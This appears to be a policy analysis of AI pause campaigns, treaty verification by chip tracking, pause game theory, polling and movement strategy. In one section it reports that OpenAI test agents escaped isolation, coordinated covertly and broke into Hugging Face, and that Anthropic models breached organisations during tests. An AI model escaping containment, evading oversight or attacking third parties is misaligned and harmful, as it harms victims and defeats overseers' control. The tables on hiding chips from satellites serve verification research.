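The top right figure, for example, is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4) ≈ 0.20. Pausing is clearly better for a country if the other pauses, but racing is the smaller loss if the other races. Each country therefore wants to match the other, as in Katja Grace's earlier game, and both are better off if they can agree to pause.

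With *C* at 1 the result is different. Racing then pays 0.57 against a country that pauses, which beats 0.50, so both countries race and get only 0.28 each. The smallest *C* at which a country will join a pause is

*C* = *W* × *L* × (1 − e^(−*B*)) ÷ 0.15 − 1,

where *L* is the country's chance of losing if both do the same thing and *B* measures the advantage of racing. Here *W* is 1, *L* is 0.5 and *B* is 1.5, so *C* must be at least 1.6. A country therefore joins if it thinks that losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good.

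The threshold varies considerably with the other assumptions. The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to three cases with equal countries.

| Case | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause, even without an agreement, if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but racing raises the chance of winning only to 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

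Between the two values, the outcome depends on trust. When the countries are unequal, the frontrunner can end up worse off. If it would win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, then at a *C* of 2 it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard prefers to race.

The game may make pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause has no downside and removes all the danger. With *C* at 4, a country whose rival pauses gains 0.30 by pausing too (0.50 − 0.20). If the delay reduced its payoff by more than that, nearly a third of the value of a safe win, it would go back to racing.

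Governments' choices also depend on what they believe *C* to be. If one puts it at 4 and the other at 1, both race, because the less worried country races anyway and the more worried one then does better by racing too. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and an order President Biden signed that year. This is weak evidence, since President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The Los Angeles Times provided better evidence in May 2026, when it described alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking.

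### Would research move abroad?

A halt in one country could drive companies and researchers to another. This is a serious problem for Britain, where a company could move its researchers and train its models on computers it already rents overseas. It is less serious for the United States, because a frontier company there would also have to move or replace a huge number of chips and find enough electricity to run them.

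The American government could forbid the export of those chips, but it could not so easily stop people from taking their knowledge abroad. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds about three months to the time the follower needs to catch up. If many researchers emigrated, the follower would catch up sooner, so a national halt might shorten the lead that made the halt seem safe. A treaty that covered the countries researchers would probably move to would largely solve this, which is another reason campaigners want one.

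### What happens when a pause ends

Factories would keep making chips during a pause unless the treaty stopped them. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after two years there would be

2⁴ = 16 times as much.

The model also assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. Companies would therefore restart at about four times their former speed and could make a year's progress in roughly three months. The jump would be larger if researchers kept discovering better algorithms.

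The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed this build-up among the ways a pause can backfire, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In that paper's calculations, if computing power stays the same, a pause that teaches researchers nothing only prolongs the danger, because existing models could still cause a catastrophe in the meantime. But if computing power grows, companies later spend less time at each dangerous stage, which can more than make up for the time spent waiting.

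That would reassure few people who fear the jump. They worry that governments, employers and safety testers couldn't keep up if a year's progress came every three months. But for the most part, the only harm these models include from faster progress is that it leaves less time for safety research.

A treaty can address the build-up of chips by capping production and by bringing chips back into use gradually. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would cap production. The pause also has to produce useful safety research. Gan assumes that a year of this research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If that is roughly right, a pause is worthwhile even if a fast restart follows, but it probably isn't if the real figure is 5%.

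### Checking a treaty through chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could check compliance with a treaty by tracking those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide this work into three tasks.

The simplest way to check that developers are complying is to watch the chips in known data centres. Inspectors would visit, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure how much electricity and network traffic the chips use. They could also rerun part of a declared training run and check that they get the same result. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

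Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. This is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier AI chips would be extremely hard to build.

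Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find a data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out for such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

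The next table shows how easy a cluster is to find and how long it would need to exceed each of three possible limits. It assumes each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, half its maximum.

| Hidden H100s | Would satellites find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 8 months | 6 years | 63 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
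| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone disguises them | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | Yes, and they are hard to disguise | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. A cluster that satellites would probably miss could pass that limit in about three weeks, but would need six years to reach 10²⁶. A strict limit keeps companies further from danger but is harder to enforce, because cheats need fewer chips to break it, while a loose one might let companies build something dangerous legally. As algorithms improve, governments will have to lower the limit, whether or not they can enforce the lower one.

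Because of this problem, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Whistleblowers and spies would help too, but small sites employ few people who could talk. The satellite estimate is uncertain because it rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

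Several other problems remain unsolved. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover ordinary gaming chips, which people might learn to link together for training. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors, and what would happen after an inspector caught someone. Scher and Thiergart warn that very capable AI might help cheaters defeat the checks.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

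Even good inspections might not preserve an agreement for long, because computing power that accumulates during a pause makes cheating quicker and gives the other side less time to notice and respond.

In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time. To make cheating no better than complying, the chance of being caught, *q*, must satisfy

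1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) = 2.5,

which gives about 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but they have to do it before the cheat draws level. As this time shrinks, they have to look harder and the monitoring costs more.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
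|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile just before month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about month 32, but if the cost doubled, the countries would never sign. If they also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research, the agreement would last until about month 25. If the country that is behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement couldn't start at the original monitoring cost.

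Gan chose these values for illustration, so month 19 is not a prediction. The trend towards shorter response times as chips accumulate is more credible than the exact date, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a long pause, such as the five-year one the AI Futures Project has proposed. A pause that long would need either much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips to slow the build-up.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs its options as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway would still have a 68% chance of going undetected. If a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone, inspectors would have to detect cheating far more reliably than the model requires.

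### Who would control the regulator?

A government that decides who may train frontier models gains a lot of power. It could license only companies that supported it, or keep the strongest models for its own army and police. If a dangerous model could one day be trained on a few hundred chips, inspectors might need to search ordinary businesses and private buildings.

Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) that costly licensing rules can also favour the largest laboratories, because smaller developers struggle to comply.

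Supporters of a slowdown can answer that a handful of company heads already hold the power, and voters can't remove them. A legislature can also limit a regulator by requiring published criteria, letting companies appeal to a court and making the regulator's powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. ControlAI's draft bill includes some of these limits for emergency shutdowns.

These safeguards work much better in a democracy than in a treaty body run by the US and China. They also work better for a halt than for a licensing system, because an official who judges each model separately has far more chances to grant favours than one who enforces a single rule against everybody. So people who worry about state power have some reason to prefer a simple ban on training above a fixed limit, even though it deals with the danger more crudely.

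### How many lives would a delay cost?

If advanced AI could cure diseases, some people would die because a slowdown delayed it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6 million preventable deaths.

Campaigners set this against the chance that AI kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, reducing that chance by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay that prevented 6 million cures would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than

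6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

A longer pause may not save more lives than are lost by delaying AI. In Gan's scenario, a joint pause of one year reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. A second year reduces it to 7%, a third to 2.3% and a fourth to 1.5%. If a catastrophe means that everyone dies, the fourth year saves about 64 million lives on average. That is far more than the delay would lose if AI could prevent a tenth of deaths, but barely more if AI could prevent nearly all of them.

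These reductions also depend on the generous assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI makes everyone safe, perhaps by stopping the other's programme. If both countries instead go on to build it after a two-year pause for joint safety research, the chance of catastrophe rises from 7% to 79%.

A slowdown wouldn't delay every cure, because most proposals exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold. Opponents of a slowdown can fairly reply that nobody knows which discoveries will need more general AI. Comparing the expected deaths from delayed cures and from extinction also treats a small chance of everyone dying as equivalent to a large number of certain deaths. Many people reject that, some because they think extinction would be worse and others because they think certain deaths should count for more.

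### Does fear of AI serve the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix criticise the whole discussion on different grounds, arguing that public fear of AI has become a moral panic. Stanley Cohen, the sociologist who made the term famous in 1972, described how the press exaggerates a minor incident, politicians and experts denounce some group as a threat to society, and the authorities impose controls that outlast the fear. The targets are usually outsiders, such as teenage gangs.

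Critics say that the people warning about AI are the ones selling it, and that their warnings also serve as marketing. They add that the warnings make a company's engineers look like the only people qualified to advise on safety, and can help the company ask for money and cheap energy to build the technology before China does.

Luccioni and LaCroix also blame the word "AI", because it covers everything from small programs that read medical scans to imaginary superintelligence. Protesters who denounce "AI" as one powerful agent repeat the companies' story about it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people talked about rogue AI, although they could have called it a security failure and asked whether OpenAI had violated the ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety.

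Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection and competition to AI companies, and to write new laws about particular uses. A court doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to decide whether a company took reasonable care. Governments could do both while still debating a pause.

Luccioni and LaCroix's account of who is raising the alarm is less convincing. Some company heads talk about extinction, but so do Yoshua Bengio, researchers who have resigned, and volunteers who earn nothing from AI. If companies profited from this fear, they would presumably welcome the campaigns it inspires, yet OpenAI's president helped to fund Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI. The label "moral panic" also implies that a fear is out of proportion to the danger. Luccioni and LaCroix treat superintelligence as speculation that may never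 come true, so anyone who thinks it likely will reject the label.

They also say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as pollution, stolen work and surveillance. This is plausible, because legislators and reporters have limited time, but they support it mostly with argument rather than measurements of what legislators or newspapers stopped discussing. Their own examples partly count against it, because they describe New York, San Francisco and Thailand halting data centre construction in response to local complaints during the same period that warnings about extinction became common.

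The same measure can serve both causes. A halt to frontier training would reduce demand for new data centres, whatever people thought of superintelligence. But it would not help an artist whose work has already been used to train a model, or someone wrongly rejected for a job by an existing system.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could narrow several of these disputes. Governments could test whether inspectors can find hidden chips by having one team conceal a cluster and another look for it. Researchers could measure how much time legislators spent on discrimination or pollution before and after warnings of extinction became common. Talks with China would show which limits and inspections its government would consider, though not whether it would keep its word. Governments may have to decide on a pause before anyone knows how quickly safety research would progress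 during one.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose two officials agree that continuing at full speed carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year halt would remove that risk but delay cures for millions of people. One might refuse to gamble with everybody's lives, or care deeply about the generations who would never be born. The other might feel a stronger duty to people who are ill now. They could also disagree about consent. FLI would keep superintelligence illegal until the public supported it, while someone who cared only about the results would allow it as soon as it was safe.

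Arguments about China often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. In the game that Roussel and colleagues describe, *C* measures how bad losing control of AI would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. Estimating it requires a factual judgement about how much damage an uncontrolled system would do, and a value judgement about whether, and by how much, that would be worse than living under a rival's domination. Two governments could read the same intelligence reports and still differ on the value judgement.

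## Has the advocacy changed laws or public opinion?

No government has yet imposed the kind of halt that PauseAI and ControlAI want. But groups that ask for safety plans and incident reports have won laws in California, New York and Illinois, and residents who oppose data centres have stopped some construction. In 2023, when many of the campaigns had barely started, most Americans already told pollsters that AI should slow down, so the campaigns probably didn't create that opinion.

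Campaigners mostly report *outputs*, such as signatures, marches and bills introduced, because these are easy to count. *Outcomes* are changes in what companies or officials do, such as a law in force or a cancelled project.

| Campaign | Outputs | Outcomes by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause | 31,810 signatures | No laboratory paused |
| ControlAI in Britain | 125 lawmakers' signatures by May 2026, two Lords debates, a bill | No law |
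| PauseAI and the protest groups | Marches of a few hundred people, thousands of emails | No law or company pause that anyone has traced to them |
| Encode and other groups that want transparency | Sponsored bills | Three state laws, one of them in force |
| Local opponents of data centres | Rallies, petitions, ballot measures | Moratoria and at least one abandoned project |

### How ControlAI compares with other British campaigns

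In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment of British lawmakers with eight other campaigns. They chose campaigns that were well known, fairly successful and varied in their methods. Two of the eight did not recruit national lawmakers. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in about two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters. The table covers the rest, with monthly rates calculated from lgonza's totals.

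| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time | Lawmakers per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
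| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate targets | About 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | Unconfirmed |
| Results UK, against poverty | Over 375 | 40 years | 0.8 | Unconfirmed |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | 0.7 |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate of the group. That is true of the total, which includes peers and legislators outside Westminster. Among MPs, who decide whether a bill passes the Commons, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge.

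lgonza attributes ControlAI's speed to briefing lawmakers directly, which avoids the difficult step of turning public enthusiasm into commitments from politicians. ControlAI also started from a weaker position than the others. When it began, only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The People's Pledge, by contrast, had a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch. These are good reasons to be impressed by 46 MPs. But the writers, who have ties to ControlAI, end by recommending that donors give it more money, so it would be useful for someone without those ties to repeat the exercise.

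In older campaigns, the number of signatures was only loosely related to whether a law passed. Zero Hour has twice as many supporters as ControlAI, but its bill has not become law. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election because supporters lost their seats. The Big Ask did get the law it wanted. MPs supported it by signing early day motions, which are statements they can sign with almost no effort or risk, but about 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI had no government bill after the same length of time.

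Ministers also meet the AI industry and its supporters far more often than they meet campaigners. In the period when ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with a minister, the industry and its supporters had at least 530. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. This doesn't prove that the companies got what they wanted, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job and ControlAI has mostly focused on Parliament.

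### What 43 disputes over AI have in common

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines how people challenge AI systems and what they get. It covers 43 cases in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable company or authority. The researchers selected these from 87 candidates found in a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and the press, and stopped when new cases no longer added anything to their categories.

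They looked for four kinds of result in each case: compensation or other relief for individuals, repair or withdrawal of a system, wider policy reform, and little or no change. By their coding, organisations abandoned the disputed system or project in 16 of the 43 cases. Six cases, including the 2023 pause letter and the hunger strike outside Anthropic, produced a symbolic result or none.

The quickest wins came when an AI system had already harmed particular people, everyone could see who was responsible, and an alternative was available. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to grade school-leavers who had been unable to sit exams. Students protested, and within days the government switched to teachers' assessments. The signatories of the pause letter were warning about harm that hadn't happened yet, and their demand threatened the commercial plans of a whole industry. Publicity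 and a broad coalition did not make up for these disadvantages. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in that position might first gather evidence and seek procedural safeguards, which is roughly what the new state transparency laws provide.

One of their own cases shows that a warning about future harm can sometimes be enough. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, by eight votes to one, after 26 local organisations campaigned to stop the technology before it spread. But the city was only giving up a tool it might have used, whereas a government that halted frontier development would be stopping rich companies from pursuing their main business.

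Pi and colleagues needed well-documented disputes, so their cases are not a random sample, and 16 out of 43 is not a reliable estimate of the usual success rate. They also treat the pause letter as finished in the year it appeared, which omits its role in inspiring PauseAI.

### Do disruptive groups help or harm the moderate ones?

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI expects disruptive protests to turn the public against the whole movement. Researchers call disruptive groups a movement's *radical flank*, and some think these groups help the movement by making its other members look reasonable.

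*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the second, participants first read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others read that its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a different, moderate climate group and rated their support for it.

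Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the violence and 69.3 among those who had not. The gap is very small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about the violence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had not only about 54% of the time. An experiment on animal rights found a gap of the same size. In that experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radicals about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

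Only tactics had this effect on support. When Simpson and colleagues gave the first group a more extreme demand, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, the moderate group gained no significant support. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would therefore not, by itself, make the pause PauseAI wants look moderate, though Stop AI's blockades might.

Other experiments have been less consistent. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave 485 people in Britain an invented news article about a campaign for sustainable university catering, and 455 Americans one about a campaign against fracking. In the British experiment, a violent minority raised support for the moderates, but in the American one it only reduced support for the violent group.

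The research group Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time and could explain some of the overall rise. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more likely to support climate policies, and possibly slightly less likely. The disruption may therefore have increased support for Friends of the Earth but not for the laws it wanted.

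These results are mildly reassuring for PauseAI. But nearly everybody in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and the experiments made it clear to participants that there were two separate groups. Far fewer people can tell PauseAI from Stop AI, and their opponents have reason to blur the difference. Simpson and colleagues warn that moderate groups could lose the benefit, or even be harmed, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. PauseAI is particularly exposed to this because the man suspected of attacking Sam Altman's home had used its chat server.

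### The nuclear freeze

Campaigners often compare themselves with the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, and *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommends it as a model. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, published a simple four-page call for both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals. She thought earlier campaigns had failed because they opposed single weapons, used technical arguments, and asked one side to disarm alone.

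That year, activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that also chose Ronald Reagan for president. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. Catholic bishops, trade unions and retired admirals joined the campaign. The march to Central Park took place just over two years after Forsberg's call.

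The movement got much less from Congress. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it had no legal force and the Senate never agreed to it. Later that month the House voted to fund tests of the MX, a new nuclear missile. Supporters credit the movement with pushing Reagan towards the arms talks of his second term. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending.

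The AI campaigns are far smaller than the nuclear freeze campaign was. More than three years after the pause letter, their marches in London and San Francisco were drawing hundreds of people. They have bills ready, with definitions and penalties, whereas the freeze resolution only listed what the president should negotiate. The freeze should still worry them as a precedent, because neither the American nor the Soviet government adopted it despite a million marchers and a string of election victories.

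### How the question changes the answer

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, describes a similar preference for caution. Verasight asked about a pause in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Data for Progress also asked about a pause, and Common Dreams covered its survey on Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill.

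| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight, 1,509 US adults | Support or oppose "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% for, 16% against |
| December 2025 | Fox News, registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
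| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew, US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right |
| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov, Americans | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

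Some of these questions make it easy to agree. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause but did not mention its possible downsides. The Data for Progress question combined a pause with a ban, so respondents could not support only one of them. The combined proposal had support across parties, from 72% of Democrats to 63% of Republicans.

The best evidence on how question wording affects answers comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It offered different alternatives to the same ban, which would have stopped companies from building AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

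| Proposal | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on AI fell by 42 percentage points, to 21%, when people could choose standards instead. Yet in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is very close to what the Future of Life Institute demands. The 82% probably exaggerates support for a ban, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they have no alternative. The 21% may understate it, since some people might want both the ban and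 the standards.

Campaigners on both sides can quote this survey honestly and give opposite impressions. PauseAI could say that voters prefer a ban to no regulation by more than three to one, while a company could say that they reject a ban by three to one. Neither figure would help a legislator much in choosing between a licensing bill and a weak transparency law, because the survey did not compare those two options.

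### Did campaigners change anyone's mind?

Many people wanted AI to slow down before most of the campaigns had done much. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an August 2023 survey in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down. In March 2026, 66% told the polling firm Ipsos that AI development needed to slow. The questions were different, so these figures don't show that support fell, but they give no sign of a large rise either. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes another 2023 survey, in which 59% of 2,407 Americans supported the pause letter.

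Worry about AI in daily life has grown. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, up 11 points in a year. Fear of losing jobs and problems with AI in schools are obvious explanations. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. If the campaigns were driving public opinion, the trend would probably be steadier.

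Advocacy can change the views of people who choose to listen to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of the book that Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or disempower humanity rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%. The comparison can't show how long these changes lasted.

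Campaigners may have more influence over how much AI matters to voters. People can believe AI is moving too fast and still vote entirely on another issue, such as food prices. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. Much of the evidence that it has become more important to voters comes from the second half of 2026, when frightening news was also coming from AI companies.

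### The attack on Hugging Face and what followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

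At the end of August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a fuller account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. It found no sign that they had set out to harm Hugging Face, though the attack did harm the company.

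Other developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also reported incidents, according to Mondaq. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and several researchers at other companies supported his warning.

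These events gave campaigners much of what the pause letter had lacked. Lawmakers now had a real example of an AI system escaping from a test. A company had been attacked, and it was widely known whose agents were responsible.

### Were lawmakers responding to the incidents or to the campaigners?

Campaigners, and the companies that supported the state laws, had already persuaded some lawmakers before the attack, without a dramatic incident to help them. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted their frontier AI laws by then, Illinois only five days earlier. All 125 signatures that ControlAI had gathered by May also came before the attack, as did the two Lords debates and Alex Sobel's amendment for an emergency shutdown.

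More lawmakers took stronger positions afterwards. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, and Sobel introduced his five days later. More than 70 British lawmakers then signed a letter supporting Sobel. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, urging the United Nations to step in over "the unsafe development of super intelligence". Parliament's human rights committee also called for an AI bill.

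In Sobel's case, the campaigners' preparation clearly mattered. He was already working with ControlAI, which had published a full draft bill in May. He introduced his bill on the day Coxon resigned, so it can't have been a response to the resignation. Without ControlAI's draft, he could still have called for a ban in September, but he could hardly have produced such a detailed bill within eight weeks of the attack, most of which fell in the summer recess.

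The case is weaker in the United States. Nobody has confirmed that ControlAI advised Sanders. He had his own reasons to oppose the technology companies, and within a week of his announcing the bill, a poll showed that it was popular. The incidents might well have been enough to make him act.

One way to test this would be to compare lawmakers whom ControlAI had briefed by July with similar ones it hadn't reached, and see which group supported a ban in September. The comparison would be imperfect, because lawmakers who accept a briefing tend to be interested already. Comparing Britain with Germany might help more, since ControlAI had worked much harder in Britain, but other differences between the countries would complicate it.

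Most likely, the incidents made lawmakers want to respond, and the campaigners influenced what some of them proposed. The incidents also helped the campaigners, since PauseAI's applications doubled after the attack. But the incidents and the campaigning together did not change the British government's position. It rejected a "kill switch" even after the summer's incidents, and Mondaq doesn't expect the next King's Speech, where ministers would normally announce an AI bill, before late 2027.

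### Data centres are a separate fight

Opponents of data centres have won far more than campaigners against frontier AI, and in much less time. About 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in November 2026, and voters passed about 33 that restrict them. Landes attributes this mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure (*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*). In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

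In June, Seattle became the largest American city to halt data centre construction. Spokane and Pierce County, also in Washington state, passed moratoria. On 4 October, hundreds of people attended 19 events calling for a statewide moratorium, according to Common Dreams. The biggest was a march of 150 people in Spokane, where residents feared that a data centre would use water they needed to fight wildfires.

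In Walla Walla, Amazon plans a data centre that could use as much electricity as Seattle. One organiser there said people had different worries, including power bills, wildlife and losing their land, but were united because "we don't trust Amazon". None of the organisers in the report mentioned superintelligence.

These campaigns have most of the advantages that Pi and colleagues associate with success. The harm is local, residents know which company is responsible, and a council can refuse permission without solving any problem in AI safety. Their study includes Peculiar, Missouri, where residents forced a developer to abandon its data centre within a year. Local officials also depend on residents' votes at the next election.

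These local victories have a limited effect on frontier AI, because a company that can't build in one town can usually try another. After Spokane passed its moratorium, activists were still watching plans for a 1,000-megawatt project in Airway Heights, just outside the city's control. That is one reason the organisers want a statewide rule, though a developer could avoid it by moving to Idaho. Many moratoria together would make training more expensive and might delay it, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

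Some politicians do want to join the two causes. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement who ran for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction. He cited the danger of bioweapons and rogue AI, and had won his party's nomination partly by addressing local fears about data centres. An alliance could bring the AI campaigners many more supporters, but it might not last. If a company built its own power plant, stopped using the town's water and paid enough local tax, many residents would have little left to object to, and the company could still train any AI model it wanted there.
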